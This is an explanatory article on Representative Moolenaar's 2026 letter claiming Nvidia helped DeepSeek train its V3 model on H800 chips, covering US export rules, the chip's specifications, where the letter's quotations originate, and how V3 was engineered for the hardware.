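# Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek in 2024: what Representative Moolenaar's letter shows

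## The companies, the H800 chip and the terms of the dispute

On 28 January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, wrote to the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He said that staff of the American chip company Nvidia had helped the Chinese company DeepSeek train an artificial intelligence model nearly as capable as the leading American ones. DeepSeek had trained it on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for China with slow links between chips to stay within US export rules. If a chip maker's engineers can show a customer how to make up for such limits, hardware restrictions are less effective than the officials who wrote them intended.

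Nvidia, of Santa Clara, California, dominates the world market for AI chips. DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, develops AI models that anyone can download and run for free. It released DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, a model built on V3 for step-by-step reasoning, in January 2025. The two models unsettled stock markets because they rivalled some of the best American models and had taken far less computing power to develop, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

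Moolenaar chairs the House Select Committee on China, which studies competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. The committee asked Nvidia for its records on DeepSeek and received records covering 2024. Moolenaar addressed his letter to Lutnick because the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency in Lutnick's department, writes the export rules.

In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), Moolenaar accepts that DeepSeek was on no American blacklist when Nvidia worked with it, and that Nvidia treated it as an ordinary commercial customer. But he argues that Nvidia's support undermined the "export-control bottlenecks" that US policy had set up. Nvidia's statement to Reuters was about the Chinese military, which the company said has plenty of domestic chips and no reason to depend on American ones. The quoted statement does not address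 the training claim.

The H800 was not always a banned chip. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) could suggest otherwise, because it described the help as coming "despite US export controls". Understanding the chip's history requires some idea of what the links between chips are for.

### Training on many chips

A large language model consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the rules for combining them. To train it, a developer feeds it text, has it predict the next fragment of a word (a "token"), measures the error, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. The developer repeats this cycle many times. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs) because these chips do thousands of such operations at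 once.

DeepSeek-V3 is too large to train on a single chip. It has 671 billion parameters, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), and the common type of H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, storing the model alone would take nine chips, and training needs several times that space for corrections and intermediate results. A single chip would also be too slow, so DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s together.

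Many chips sharing a model have to exchange data constantly. If each chip works on different text, they must pool their corrections before the next cycle can start. If different chips hold different layers, each layer's output has to travel to the next. DeepSeek-V3 adds another kind of traffic because it is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, which sit on different chips. According to figures from Zhao and colleagues, a token is a list of about 7,000 numbers that goes to nine experts, at one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. That comes to roughly 190 kilobytes per token in a single layer, before any measures to reduce the traffic, and the model has 61 layers.

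This traffic travels over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips in the same server (usually eight of them), and InfiniBand, the network that joins one server to another. Manufacturers quote the two speeds in ways that are hard to compare. The H800's NVLink rate of 400 gigabytes per second counts both directions, so it is 200 each way, and DeepSeek's engineers could get about 160 of that. An InfiniBand card rated at 400 giga*bits* per second moves 50 gigabytes per second, or about 40 in practice. Data therefore moves about four times as fast within an H800 server as between servers.

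Developers measure training in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so 2,048 chips running for a day use 49,152. Time a chip spends waiting for data counts the same as time it spends calculating. Slow links therefore raise the number of GPU-hours that training takes, while better software reduces it.

### The rule of 2022 and the chip it produced

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), created a new category of controlled chip with effect from 21 October. A chip belonged to it only if it met two conditions at once:

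- its total rate of data transfer to and from other chips, memory aside, was 600 gigabytes per second or more; and
- its arithmetic score was 4,800 or more, the score being the number of bits in each operation multiplied by the trillions of operations per second.

As an example of a chip just at the second threshold, the Bureau gives one that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

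Nvidia's best chip at the time, the H100, far exceeded both limits. Nvidia lists the server version at 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The second figure assumes that the chip skips certain zeros, a shortcut the rule disregards. Without the shortcut the figure halves, but the score is still about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Exporters needed a licence to send such a chip to China, and the Bureau reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial.

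The rule covered a chip only if both its calculating speed and its link bandwidth were high enough. Officials had singled out fast links because they make a chip suitable for working in large groups in data centres and supercomputers, as Fortune (2023) explained. But the rule set no limit on calculating speed for a chip with slow enough links, so Nvidia could keep the H100's full calculating speed and reduce only its bandwidth.

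Nvidia first released the A800, an export version of the older A100, in late 2022. In March 2023 the company confirmed that it had also made an export version of the H100, the H800, and that the cloud divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Nvidia would not describe the changes but said the 800 series complied fully with the rules. A chip industry source in China said, in a longer version of the article, that the main change was a transfer rate of about half the H100's.

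### The rule of 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap on 17 October 2023 with a rule that "removes 'interconnect bandwidth' as a parameter" for identifying restricted chips (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). The arithmetic threshold stayed at 4,800 but was renamed "total processing performance", and meeting it was now enough to restrict a chip. A second test, based on performance relative to the chip's area, covered smaller chips that a buyer might otherwise have combined in large numbers.

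The full text is inconsistent on this point. In reply to a public comment, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it is keeping the transfer-rate parameter. But the description of the revised control a few pages later matches the press release and doesn't include that parameter. The reply looks like a drafting error.

The Bureau also explains the change in the full text. While reviewing the first year of controls, it learned that some chips outside them offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Bureau does not name the H800 in that passage, but Nvidia (2023), in a filing to the US securities regulator on the day of the announcement, listed it among the products that would now need a licence.

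The press release gives 16 November 2023 as the date the bar took effect, while the version in the Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), gives 17 November. The H800 was covered earlier. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to data-centre chips scoring 4,800 or more, including the H800, according to a later company filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs*. Exporters could still apply for licences, but the Bureau again presumed refusal for China, and it extended the requirement to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

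Nvidia could export the H800 to China under the 2022 thresholds for about seven months after announcing it, but could no longer ship it there when its staff dealt with DeepSeek in 2024. Moolenaar's phrase "export-controlled chips" is accurate for the H800 only after those seven months.

### What Nvidia took out of the chip

Zhao and colleagues, who worked with the H800 daily, report that it has less NVLink bandwidth than the H100 (400 gigabytes per second, down from 900) and is slower at arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs*, a product guide for server buyers, lists the same two differences and no others. The guide covers the plug-in card, and DeepSeek used the faster version built into eight-chip servers, but the card's specifications can be compared like for like with those in Nvidia's H100 datasheet.

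| Plug-in card version | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 |
| 64-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 26 | 0.8 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (BF16)* | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (FP8)* | 3,026 | 3,026 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 2 | 2 |

*Trillion operations per second, with the zero-skipping shortcut.

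The 64-bit figure shows the largest cut in the table, about 97 per cent, but it matters least here. Scientists need 64-bit precision for physical simulations, including those of weapons. Language models train well on much less precise numbers, mostly 16-bit, and DeepSeek did a large part of V3's arithmetic in FP8, an eight-bit format that is faster and takes less memory but is less precise. The H800 matches the H100 exactly in both of those formats. The 64-bit cut also did not help the chip meet the 2022 thresholds, because the rule used a chip's highest arithmetic score in any format. The card version of the H800 scores about 12,100 by that method, two and a half times the limit.

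Only the bandwidth cut mattered for the 2022 rule. Adding the 128 gigabytes per second of the chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server to NVLink's 400 gives 528, still under the rule's threshold of 600.

### What a slower link costs

The H800 was therefore handicapped only in communication between chips inside a server. InfiniBand cards were bought separately, and DeepSeek fitted eight to each server, one per chip. Zhao and colleagues describe this as compensation for the weaker NVLink.

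How much a slow link slows training depends on the software. Suppose, as an invented example, that one training cycle takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic, plus 40 milliseconds of NVLink transfers on an H100 or 90 on an H800. If the chips calculate first and communicate afterwards, the cycle takes 140 milliseconds on the H100 and 190 on the H800, so training on the H800 needs 36 per cent more GPU-hours. If the software instead sends one batch's data while the chip is calculating on another, the transfers finish during the arithmetic, and the cycle takes 100 milliseconds on either chip.

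This works only while the transfers take less time than the arithmetic. Transfers that take 60 milliseconds on the H100 take 135 on the H800, and however well the programmers schedule them, the last 35 milliseconds run after the arithmetic has finished. Cutting the traffic by a third shortens the transfers to 90 milliseconds, so they can again finish during the arithmetic.

DeepSeek used both remedies, and both had drawbacks. During training, up to 20 of the processor blocks on each H800 handled communication instead of the model's arithmetic. The programming is also hard because it requires close knowledge of how the chip moves data, which the chip's designer could plausibly help with.

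It is less clear that such help undermined the bandwidth limit in particular. The Bureau dropped that limit in October 2023, before any of the events in Nvidia's 2024 records, after concluding that chips outside its controls could train models nearly as well as the controlled ones. Evidently, Chinese buyers with capable programmers could get most of that performance on their own, or the Bureau expected that they soon would.

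The remaining limit in 2024 was on quantity. DeepSeek's network design could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over two thousand, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to "policy and regulatory constraints". This limit makes Moolenaar's argument stronger than the version he gave. A developer that cannot buy more chips can get more training done only by wasting fewer hours on the chips it owns, so an engineer who saves it a tenth of its GPU-hours helps it about as much as two hundred more H800s would.

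## What the letter says and where its quoted words come from

In his finding on training, Moolenaar quotes 20 words. Eighteen of them also appear, word for word, in a paper that DeepSeek published in December 2024, thirteen months before his letter. Neither Nvidia nor the committee appears to have published the records that would show whether Nvidia's engineers saved DeepSeek any GPU-hours.

### How the committee got the records

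The inquiry initially concerned Nvidia's chips rather than its engineers. On 16 April 2025 the committee released *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report that Moolenaar presented with Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat. *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), by the consultancy ML Strategies, lists the report's four main findings. DeepSeek sends data about its American users to China, and its chatbot alters or suppresses answers on subjects the Communist Party finds sensitive. The company very probably built its models partly by "distillation", or training one model on the outputs of another. It also reportedly uses tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that US rules bar from China.

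*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), a press release from the House Select Committee on China, announced a formal letter to Nvidia about sales to China and Southeast Asia, prompted by the finding about chips. Under the heading "Corporate Complicity", the committee complains that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had the company design a modified chip to exploit gaps in the rules after October 2023. None of the findings in the release concerns help from Nvidia's engineers.

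The letter to Nvidia went further than sales. According to ML Strategies, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked for:

- a list of customers in China and certain other Asian countries that had bought particular AI chips;
- Nvidia's communications with DeepSeek; and
- any contracts between Nvidia and Chinese entities that the US government had prohibited or restricted.

The customer list was to cover 11 Asian countries and every buyer of more than 499 AI chips since 2020, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2025). Tom's Hardware said the request for communications extended to entities related to DeepSeek. Nvidia had two weeks to answer, until 30 April. It said publicly at the time that it follows "the government's directions to the letter", and that the products it bills to Singapore go to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not to China.

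Moolenaar's January 2026 letter presumably draws on what Nvidia handed over in response to the request for communications. He writes only that the committee asked for documents "to understand its relationship with DeepSeek". No Democrat signed this letter. Its findings are the chairman's reading of the records, not an agreed report by the committee, which has 23 members from both parties (Channels TV, 2026).

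Readers can't check that reading, because Moolenaar attached none of the records. Seven of his letter's eight footnotes cite public sources, and the other explains what a NIM is (Nvidia's packaged, supported container for running an AI model). None identifies an Nvidia document by date, author or page. The committee's press release of the following day, *Moolenaar: Nvidia Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army* (2026), links only to the letter and repeats neither of the quotations about training. The committee does publish some of what it collects. On 4 December 2026, three days after interviewing Huang, it released the transcript, which runs to 253 pages according to Ruwitch's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

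### Which months the records cover

Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, wrote that the documents cover Nvidia's activities "from 2024", which can mean "during 2024" or "since 2024". Moolenaar does not specify the period in his letter.

"Since 2024" fits the letter better than "in 2024". Moolenaar quotes Nvidia material about the "open-source DeepSeek-R1 model", and DeepSeek did not release R1 until January 2025. Unless he took the phrase from something Nvidia had already made public, the Nvidia records he used must run into 2025.

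Moolenaar dates none of the records he quotes, and their dates matter for the claim about training. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, after a main training run of less than two months, so Nvidia staff could have influenced that run with advice they gave in the summer of 2024 but not with anything they wrote in 2025.

### The two findings, statement by statement

Moolenaar sets out two numbered findings: that Nvidia enabled DeepSeek to reach "frontier" performance on export-controlled chips, and that Nvidia moved to distribute DeepSeek's models to its own business customers. Each finding mixes words from the records with Moolenaar's account of them and his conclusions. In the table, quotation marks appear only where he used them.

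| Statement | Kind |
|---|---|
| **On training** | |
| Nvidia technology development personnel helped DeepSeek achieve major gains in training efficiency | Paraphrase of the records |
| The gains came through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" | Quotation |
| Nvidia's internal reporting boasted of the result | Paraphrase |
| "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training" | Quotation |
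| This is less than US developers typically need for frontier-scale models | Moolenaar's comparison, with no source |
| Nvidia's support allowed DeepSeek to get near-frontier performance from "deprecated" H800 chips | Inference, with one quoted word |
| The support undermined the bottlenecks that export controls were meant to create | Inference |
| **On distribution** | |
| Nvidia proposed "offering DeepSeek as an NVIDIA NIM" | Quotation, except for "proposed" |
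| Nvidia used R1 for "automatically generating GPU attention kernels without explicit programming" | Quotation from unspecified "materials" |
| This made DeepSeek easier to run and adopt worldwide | Inference |

Only the first row describes Nvidia's staff doing anything for DeepSeek's training, and it is in Moolenaar's words. The two quotations that follow describe the method and the result without mentioning Nvidia.

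The verbs also get stronger as the finding goes on. Moolenaar's paraphrase is that Nvidia's personnel "helped", a word that would fit anything from a few answered emails to months of joint programming. His heading has "enabled" and his conclusion has "allowed", which imply that DeepSeek could not have done it alone. He quotes nothing from the records on what DeepSeek could or could not have done alone. (The performance shrinks in the meantime, from "frontier" in the heading to "near-frontier" in the conclusion.)

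The letter's account of how much Nvidia helped raises a similar difficulty. Moolenaar twice calls the support "extensive", but he also concedes that Nvidia treated DeepSeek as a legitimate commercial partner "deserving of standard technical support". These descriptions could both be accurate, because a chip maker may give a lot of help to every large customer. But if the support was standard, other buyers of the same chips could get it too, so it does not explain why DeepSeek trained so cheaply. Moolenaar's argument about export controls depends on the help having been exceptional, while his argument that Nvidia could not tell a civilian customer from a military one depends on it having been ordinary.

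The best quotation about the relationship is in Moolenaar's opening paragraph, outside both findings. He reports that Nvidia's stated purpose in dealing with DeepSeek was "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel and improve NVIDIA's products". In business jargon, a flywheel is a process that feeds itself. Here it presumably means that good software for Nvidia's chips attracts AI developers, whose work then attracts more buyers. The words are plainly Nvidia's own, and they show that the company acknowledged a relationship and expected to gain from it, but they don't describe any work on V3. Moolenaar introduces them with "asserts", so they could come from a record made at the time or from Nvidia's later explanation to the committee.

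### The same words in DeepSeek's paper

DeepSeek published a paper on how it built and trained V3, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), when it released the model. Both of Moolenaar's quotations about training appear in it.

The sentence about GPU-hours comes from the abstract, the summary on the first page. The original begins with "Despite its excellent performance", which is not in Moolenaar's version. The remaining eleven words are identical, including the abbreviation "2.788M".

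The phrase about co-design comes from the introduction, where DeepSeek writes that it achieved V3's low training cost "through our optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Moolenaar's quotation starts at "optimized", and the word before the quotation marks is "an" instead of "our". The change is small, and an Nvidia employee may have made it before the committee saw the text. But "our" refers to DeepSeek, and without it readers could take the phrase for a description of Nvidia's work.

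"Co-design" is also easy to misread out of context. DeepSeek means that it planned three things together so that each would suit the others: the algorithms, the frameworks (the software that runs the training) and the use of the hardware. The "co-" refers to those three things, not to two companies. The Bloomberg editor who wrote in a headline that Nvidia had worked to "co-design" a DeepSeek model evidently took the term to mean a joint project.

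The matching wording is not plausibly a coincidence. Two people would hardly write an eleven-word sentence with the same four-digit figure and the same "only" independently, though they might both arrive at a phrase like "algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". The paragraph of the introduction that contains the co-design phrase then gives the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours. Anyone condensing that paragraph would explain the efficiency by co-design and then give the figure, as Moolenaar's finding does.

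Neither the paper's abstract nor its introduction mentions help from Nvidia. This is weak evidence that Nvidia didn't help, since companies rarely thank suppliers in the opening pages of a technical paper.

### The quotation about attention kernels

A phrase in the finding on distribution has a similar background. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, and attention is the step in which a language model computes how relevant the parts of a text are to one another. Attention takes a lot of computing, so engineers spend a lot of time writing fast kernels for it. NVIDIA's public post *Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling* describes an experiment in which its engineers had R1 write them instead. Pinkston (2025) covered the experiment on 13 February 2025.

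Moolenaar's wording here is close to the post's but not identical. In the post, the aim of the experiment was to "automatically generate GPU attention kernels" that were correct and suited to different kinds of attention, "without any explicit programming". Moolenaar's version, "automatically generating GPU attention kernels without explicit programming", changes the form of the verb and omits the middle of the sentence and the word "any". His other fragment, "open-source DeepSeek-R1 model", is also close to the post, where R1 is "one of the newest open-source models".

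The quoted sentence looks like one that a colleague shortened for a summary, though the engineers may instead have written a short internal description first and expanded it for publication. Either way, Moolenaar was quoting an account of work that Nvidia had advertised eleven months earlier. The post ended by directing readers to an available NIM for R1, so what he presents as an internal proposal was already a public product when the post appeared.

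The kernel quotation also suggests that the records Moolenaar drew on include text that closely follows published writing about DeepSeek. The training quotations may come from similar text.

### How DeepSeek's words could have reached Nvidia's records

The simplest explanation is that somebody at Nvidia read DeepSeek's paper and summarised it for colleagues. Nvidia had good reason to circulate the news. A customer had trained one of the best open models on Nvidia chips, and investors would soon ask whether such efficiency meant that developers needed fewer of them. Moolenaar writes that the GPU-hours sentence comes from "internal reporting", which is consistent with such a summary. He hears boasting in the sentence, but the word "only" comes from DeepSeek's paper.

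The shared wording would be much more significant if Nvidia's staff had helped to write the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* or commented on a draft, because it would then be evidence of close work between the two companies. There is no public sign that they did. The report's title page names DeepSeek-AI as the author, and "we" in the abstract and introduction always refers to the people who built the model.

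The date on the Nvidia record would largely settle this. A record older than the paper would mean that DeepSeek had shared its text, or at least its figures, with Nvidia before publication. If the record dates from January 2025 or later, the words could have been copied from the paper, which anybody could download by then. The committee has the record and could release the date without disclosing anything else in it.

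The records may also contain more than Moolenaar quoted. His reference to "technology development personnel" does not come from DeepSeek's abstract or introduction, so someone at Nvidia or on the committee's staff must have connected a particular group of employees with DeepSeek's training. Suppose, hypothetically, that an Nvidia manager wrote a report that described the manager's team's support for DeepSeek and included a sentence copied from the paper about how few GPU-hours V3 had needed. Moolenaar would then be right that Nvidia's records describe help, but wrong to use DeepSeek's GPU-hour total as a measure of what that help achieved.

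Moolenaar's choice of quotations counts somewhat against the idea that the records contain much stronger material. He was trying to persuade a cabinet secretary, and an email in which an Nvidia engineer fixed a serious problem in V3's training would have helped him far more than a sentence from an abstract. He could have left such an email out because Nvidia asked the committee to keep technical details confidential, or because his staff found them hard to follow. His staff may also not have known that the sentences they picked were DeepSeek's, and so have thought they were already quoting Nvidia's account of its own success.

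An Nvidia employee who had never dealt with DeepSeek could have written both training quotations after briefly reading the paper. The quotations would look the same whether Nvidia had given DeepSeek a lot of help or none, so they are not evidence of either.

The remaining evidence is Moolenaar's paraphrase of Nvidia's records, according to which Nvidia personnel helped DeepSeek achieve major gains. This deserves some weight, because Nvidia also holds the documents and could have embarrassed him if they contained nothing of the kind. But he was also arguing for a policy, and a paraphrase can easily turn "answered the customer's questions about the H800" into "helped achieve major training efficiency gains". On this evidence, it is fairly credible that Nvidia gave some help, but how much is unknown.

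### How the press reported the quotations

Nobody appears to have pointed out either match in public. Reuters quoted Moolenaar's sentence, including both training quotations, and did not mention where else they could be found. Bloomberg went further than Moolenaar by introducing the co-design phrase as "what Nvidia called" the work. It also moved "an" inside the quotation marks, so the published phrase differs from DeepSeek's in the one word that identifies whose work it was. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, dropped the quotation marks and reported, citing Moolenaar, that Nvidia's support worked by "co-optimizing algorithms, software and hardware".

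Tom's Hardware came closest to identifying the source of the letter's quoted words. Its article, also available on 3DTested as *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be 'nonsensical'*, referred readers to DeepSeek's technical report for more on the use of H800s, but did not compare the report's wording with the letter's.

Within about a day of the letter, reports were presenting a phrase that DeepSeek's engineers wrote about themselves as Nvidia's description of what Nvidia did. Later articles that cite "Nvidia records" for the co-design claim are not independent evidence if they rely on these reports or on the letter.

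### R1 in the claim, V3 in the evidence

Moolenaar introduces his findings by writing that Nvidia's support "allowed DeepSeek to dramatically improve R1", but the evidence that follows is about V3. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and training V3 more efficiently left it with more computing time for other work. However, the 2.788 million GPU-hours cover only V3's training, and neither finding describes any change to R1. Nvidia's proposal to package the model would have made it easier to use, and the kernel experiment used R1 to improve Nvidia's software.

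The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that the last stage of training V3 included transferring reasoning ability to it from a model in the R1 series. Some version of R1 therefore existed before V3 was finished and helped to improve it. Anyone who argues that Nvidia improved R1 by making V3 cheaper would have to specify which version of R1 they mean.

Moolenaar had given a different account of R1's origins six months earlier. In a July 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), he wrote that H20 chips "directly enabled the development" of R1. The H20 is another chip Nvidia designed for China, to comply with the October 2023 rule. Both accounts could be true, since DeepSeek could have used H20s and also benefited from Nvidia's advice on H800s. But in each letter Moolenaar credited R1 to the Nvidia product or service he wanted the department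 to restrict at the time, which is a reason to be cautious about his use of "enabled" and "allowed".

Bloomberg repeated the mismatch by attributing R1's performance to co-design for the H800. The Reuters article *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) avoided it by reporting Moolenaar's claim as being about DeepSeek's "models", in the plural.

### The replies

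Nvidia's reply to Reuters dealt with the Chinese military. Tom's Hardware and Channels TV quoted a further passage, in which the company said the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors". It added that America should want its industry to compete for "vetted and approved" commercial customers.

This description is an odd one for Moolenaar, a Republican who ended his letter by promising to support the administration's AI strategy. It makes more sense as a defence of chip sales, because the Trump administration had approved exports of the more powerful H200 to China earlier that month, and Moolenaar wanted the conditions enforced so strictly that they might stop those exports altogether.

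Nvidia did not confirm or deny that its staff had helped DeepSeek with training, as Tom's Hardware also noticed. This makes some help slightly more likely, because a company that had given none could simply have said so. But companies often decline to discuss individual customers, especially while a congressional committee is investigating them. Nvidia had the records and could also easily have replied that Moolenaar's two most striking quotations came from a paper by DeepSeek. Perhaps its press office had not noticed this, or perhaps the company did not want a public argument over what else the records contained.

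Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told Reuters that China opposes stretching the idea of national security too far and politicizing trade and technology, and hoped the United States would help keep supply chains stable. Liu did not discuss the facts. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, which was sent outside business hours in China.

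## How DeepSeek-V3 was fitted to the H800

The "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" in Moolenaar's letter refers to engineering choices that DeepSeek has described in detail. They matter for his argument because they show which limits DeepSeek had to work around. Only one of them, avoiding a common technique called tensor parallelism, mainly addresses the slow NVLink that made the H800 exportable. Most of the others deal with InfiniBand, which Nvidia had not slowed down, or with overhead that occurs on every chip in the H800's generation, Hopper.

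### A model made of small experts

V3 processes text in 61 layers. Each layer begins with attention, which relates the tokens to one another, and ends with a step that processes each token separately. In the first three layers, an ordinary network does this second step. In the other 58, DeepSeek replaced that network with 257 small ones, called experts. Every token uses the one shared expert and eight of the 256 routed experts.

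Each expert has about 44 million parameters (three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers). The experts account for about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only nine of them per layer, so the model uses just 37 billion parameters per token, which reduces the computation needed on any chip. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes 250 billion arithmetic operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token.

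The model picks experts by a simple calculation. When a token reaches the experts it is a list of 7,168 numbers, *u*. Every routed expert *i* has a list of the same length, *eᵢ*, which DeepSeek trains along with the rest of the model. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products measures how well token and expert match, and a standard function (the sigmoid) turns the total into a score *sᵢ* between 0 and 1. The token goes to the eight experts with the highest scores. Dividing each of those eight scores by their sum gives the weights *gᵢ*, and the output of the step is

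*u* + shared(*u*) + Σ *gᵢ* · expertᵢ(*u*),

with the sum running over the eight chosen experts.

Two other parts of the architecture have little to do with links between chips. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data the model stores about earlier tokens, which mainly helps when people use the finished model. DeepSeek-V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict both the next token and the one after it. DeepSeek tested this on a model with 229 billion parameters. The score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 44.5 to 53.7, while the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 67.5 to 66.6.

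### Keeping the experts equally busy

A training step can't finish until the busiest chip does. With 64 chips working on 4,096 tokens each, an even split would give every routed expert in a layer 8,192 tokens. If the experts on one chip receive 50% more than that, the other 63 chips have to wait for it.

Developers usually deal with this by adding a penalty for uneven loads to the error that training reduces. The penalty evens out the load, but it also interferes with learning to predict text. DeepSeek instead gave every expert a bias, *bᵢ*. The model chooses the eight experts with the highest *sᵢ* + *bᵢ*, but still computes their weights from *sᵢ* alone. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount.

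Suppose two experts are candidates for the last place among those that process a token. One scores 0.62 and has a bias of −0.03 because it has been overloaded. The other scores 0.60 and has a bias of +0.01. The model chooses the second expert, whose total is 0.61 against 0.59 for the first, but weights its output by the original 0.60. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

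The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares the two methods on models with 229 billion parameters. With the bias, HumanEval rose from 40.2 to 46.3 and MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.2. A smaller experiment suggests that the improvement comes from balancing over a whole batch of texts instead of within each text, which leaves experts freer to specialise in subjects such as mathematics. Models with a billion parameters reached a loss (average prediction error) of 2.258 with a penalty on each text, and 2.253 with either the bias or a penalty on the whole batch. So the bias is a good way to balance the load, but a penalty on the whole batch apparently is too.

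### Four servers per token

DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 routed experts over 64 chips in eight servers, four to a chip. A token's eight experts can therefore be in eight different servers, and InfiniBand carries all the traffic between servers.

DeepSeek reduced this traffic in two ways. First, if several of a token's experts are in the same server, the sending chip transmits the token to that server only once, and NVLink carries copies to the right chips within it. Second, DeepSeek limited each token to four servers. The software adds up the two best expert scores in each server, keeps the four servers with the highest totals, and picks the token's eight experts from those servers.

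Zhao and colleagues calculate the saving for a token whose eight best experts are on eight different servers. If sending the token to one server takes time *t*, sending it to all eight takes 8*t*, and the four-server limit cuts this to 4*t*. Each copy of a token is about 7 kilobytes on the way out and 14 on the way back. At a practical 40 gigabytes per second, sending 4,096 tokens out and back takes about 17.6 milliseconds per layer if each token goes to eight servers, and 8.8 if it goes to four.

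That is the worst case. If each token's eight experts were chosen at random, they would lie in 5.3 different servers on average. Sending one copy per server would then save more than the limit, since it would cut the average from 8 copies to 5.3, and the limit would cut it from 5.3 to 4 or fewer. The limit also forces some tokens to use experts that suit them less well. Zhao and colleagues write that they checked how routing affected accuracy, but do not give the result.

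The four-server limit compensates for InfiniBand's slower speed, although DeepSeek presents it as an adaptation to the H800. NVLink is about four times as fast as InfiniBand on the H800 and about nine times as fast on the H100, so keeping traffic inside the server helps even more on the H100. An American company training the same model on H100s with the same network cards would have had the same reason to use the limit.

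NVLink had capacity to spare for this traffic, even at the H800's reduced speed. DeepSeek calculated that NVLink can pass on 3.2 copies of a token in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver the token to a server. Each token goes to eight experts in four servers, so each server needs only two copies on average. DeepSeek estimated that V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token without taking any longer to communicate.

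### Dividing the model among the chips

The H800's NVLink would have been a much bigger handicap with tensor parallelism. In this method, the developer cuts each large table of parameters into strips and gives one to each chip. Each chip then produces only a partial result, and the chips have to combine these results before the next operation can start. They do this several times per layer, and it is hard to give them other work in the meantime.

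By a rough calculation, if eight chips used tensor parallelism to share a batch of 4,096 tokens, each would have to send about 100 megabytes every time they combined results. That would take 0.64 milliseconds at the 160 gigabytes per second DeepSeek got from the H800's NVLink, and 0.29 milliseconds on an H100 that reached the same share of its rated speed. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism in training because NVLink bandwidth was limited. They still sometimes use it to run the finished model, because it shortens the wait for an answer.

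V3's training relied on two other ways of dividing a model:

- **Pipeline parallelism** gives different layers to different chips. DeepSeek used 16 stages of about four layers each, so a chip only has to pass on its output once every few layers.
- **Expert parallelism** gives different experts to different chips, in this case 64.

Dividing 2,048 chips by 16 stages leaves 128 for each stage, enough for two groups of 64 that work on different text.

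Nvidia's engineers made a slightly different choice for the H100. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes how they tuned V3's training on 1,024 H100s with Nvidia's own software. They also divided the experts among 64 chips, but they used only eight pipeline stages and used tensor parallelism to split the attention step between pairs of chips. They did this to fit the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. On a newer chip with 192 gigabytes they dropped tensor parallelism, and they advise developers to use as little of it as possible on any hardware.

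### Communicating during the arithmetic

Even with these measures, the traffic between experts would have taken about as long as the arithmetic, according to DeepSeek. Doing one after the other would have left the chips idle about half the time, so DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe to overlap them.

The schedule depends on the order of work in training. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the layers from first to last and the model makes its predictions. In the backward pass, the errors go through the layers in reverse. At each layer, a GPU computes the errors for the layer below and the corrections to the layer's own parameters. Work on the layer below cannot start until its errors are ready, but the corrections can wait, so the GPU can compute them when it would otherwise be idle.

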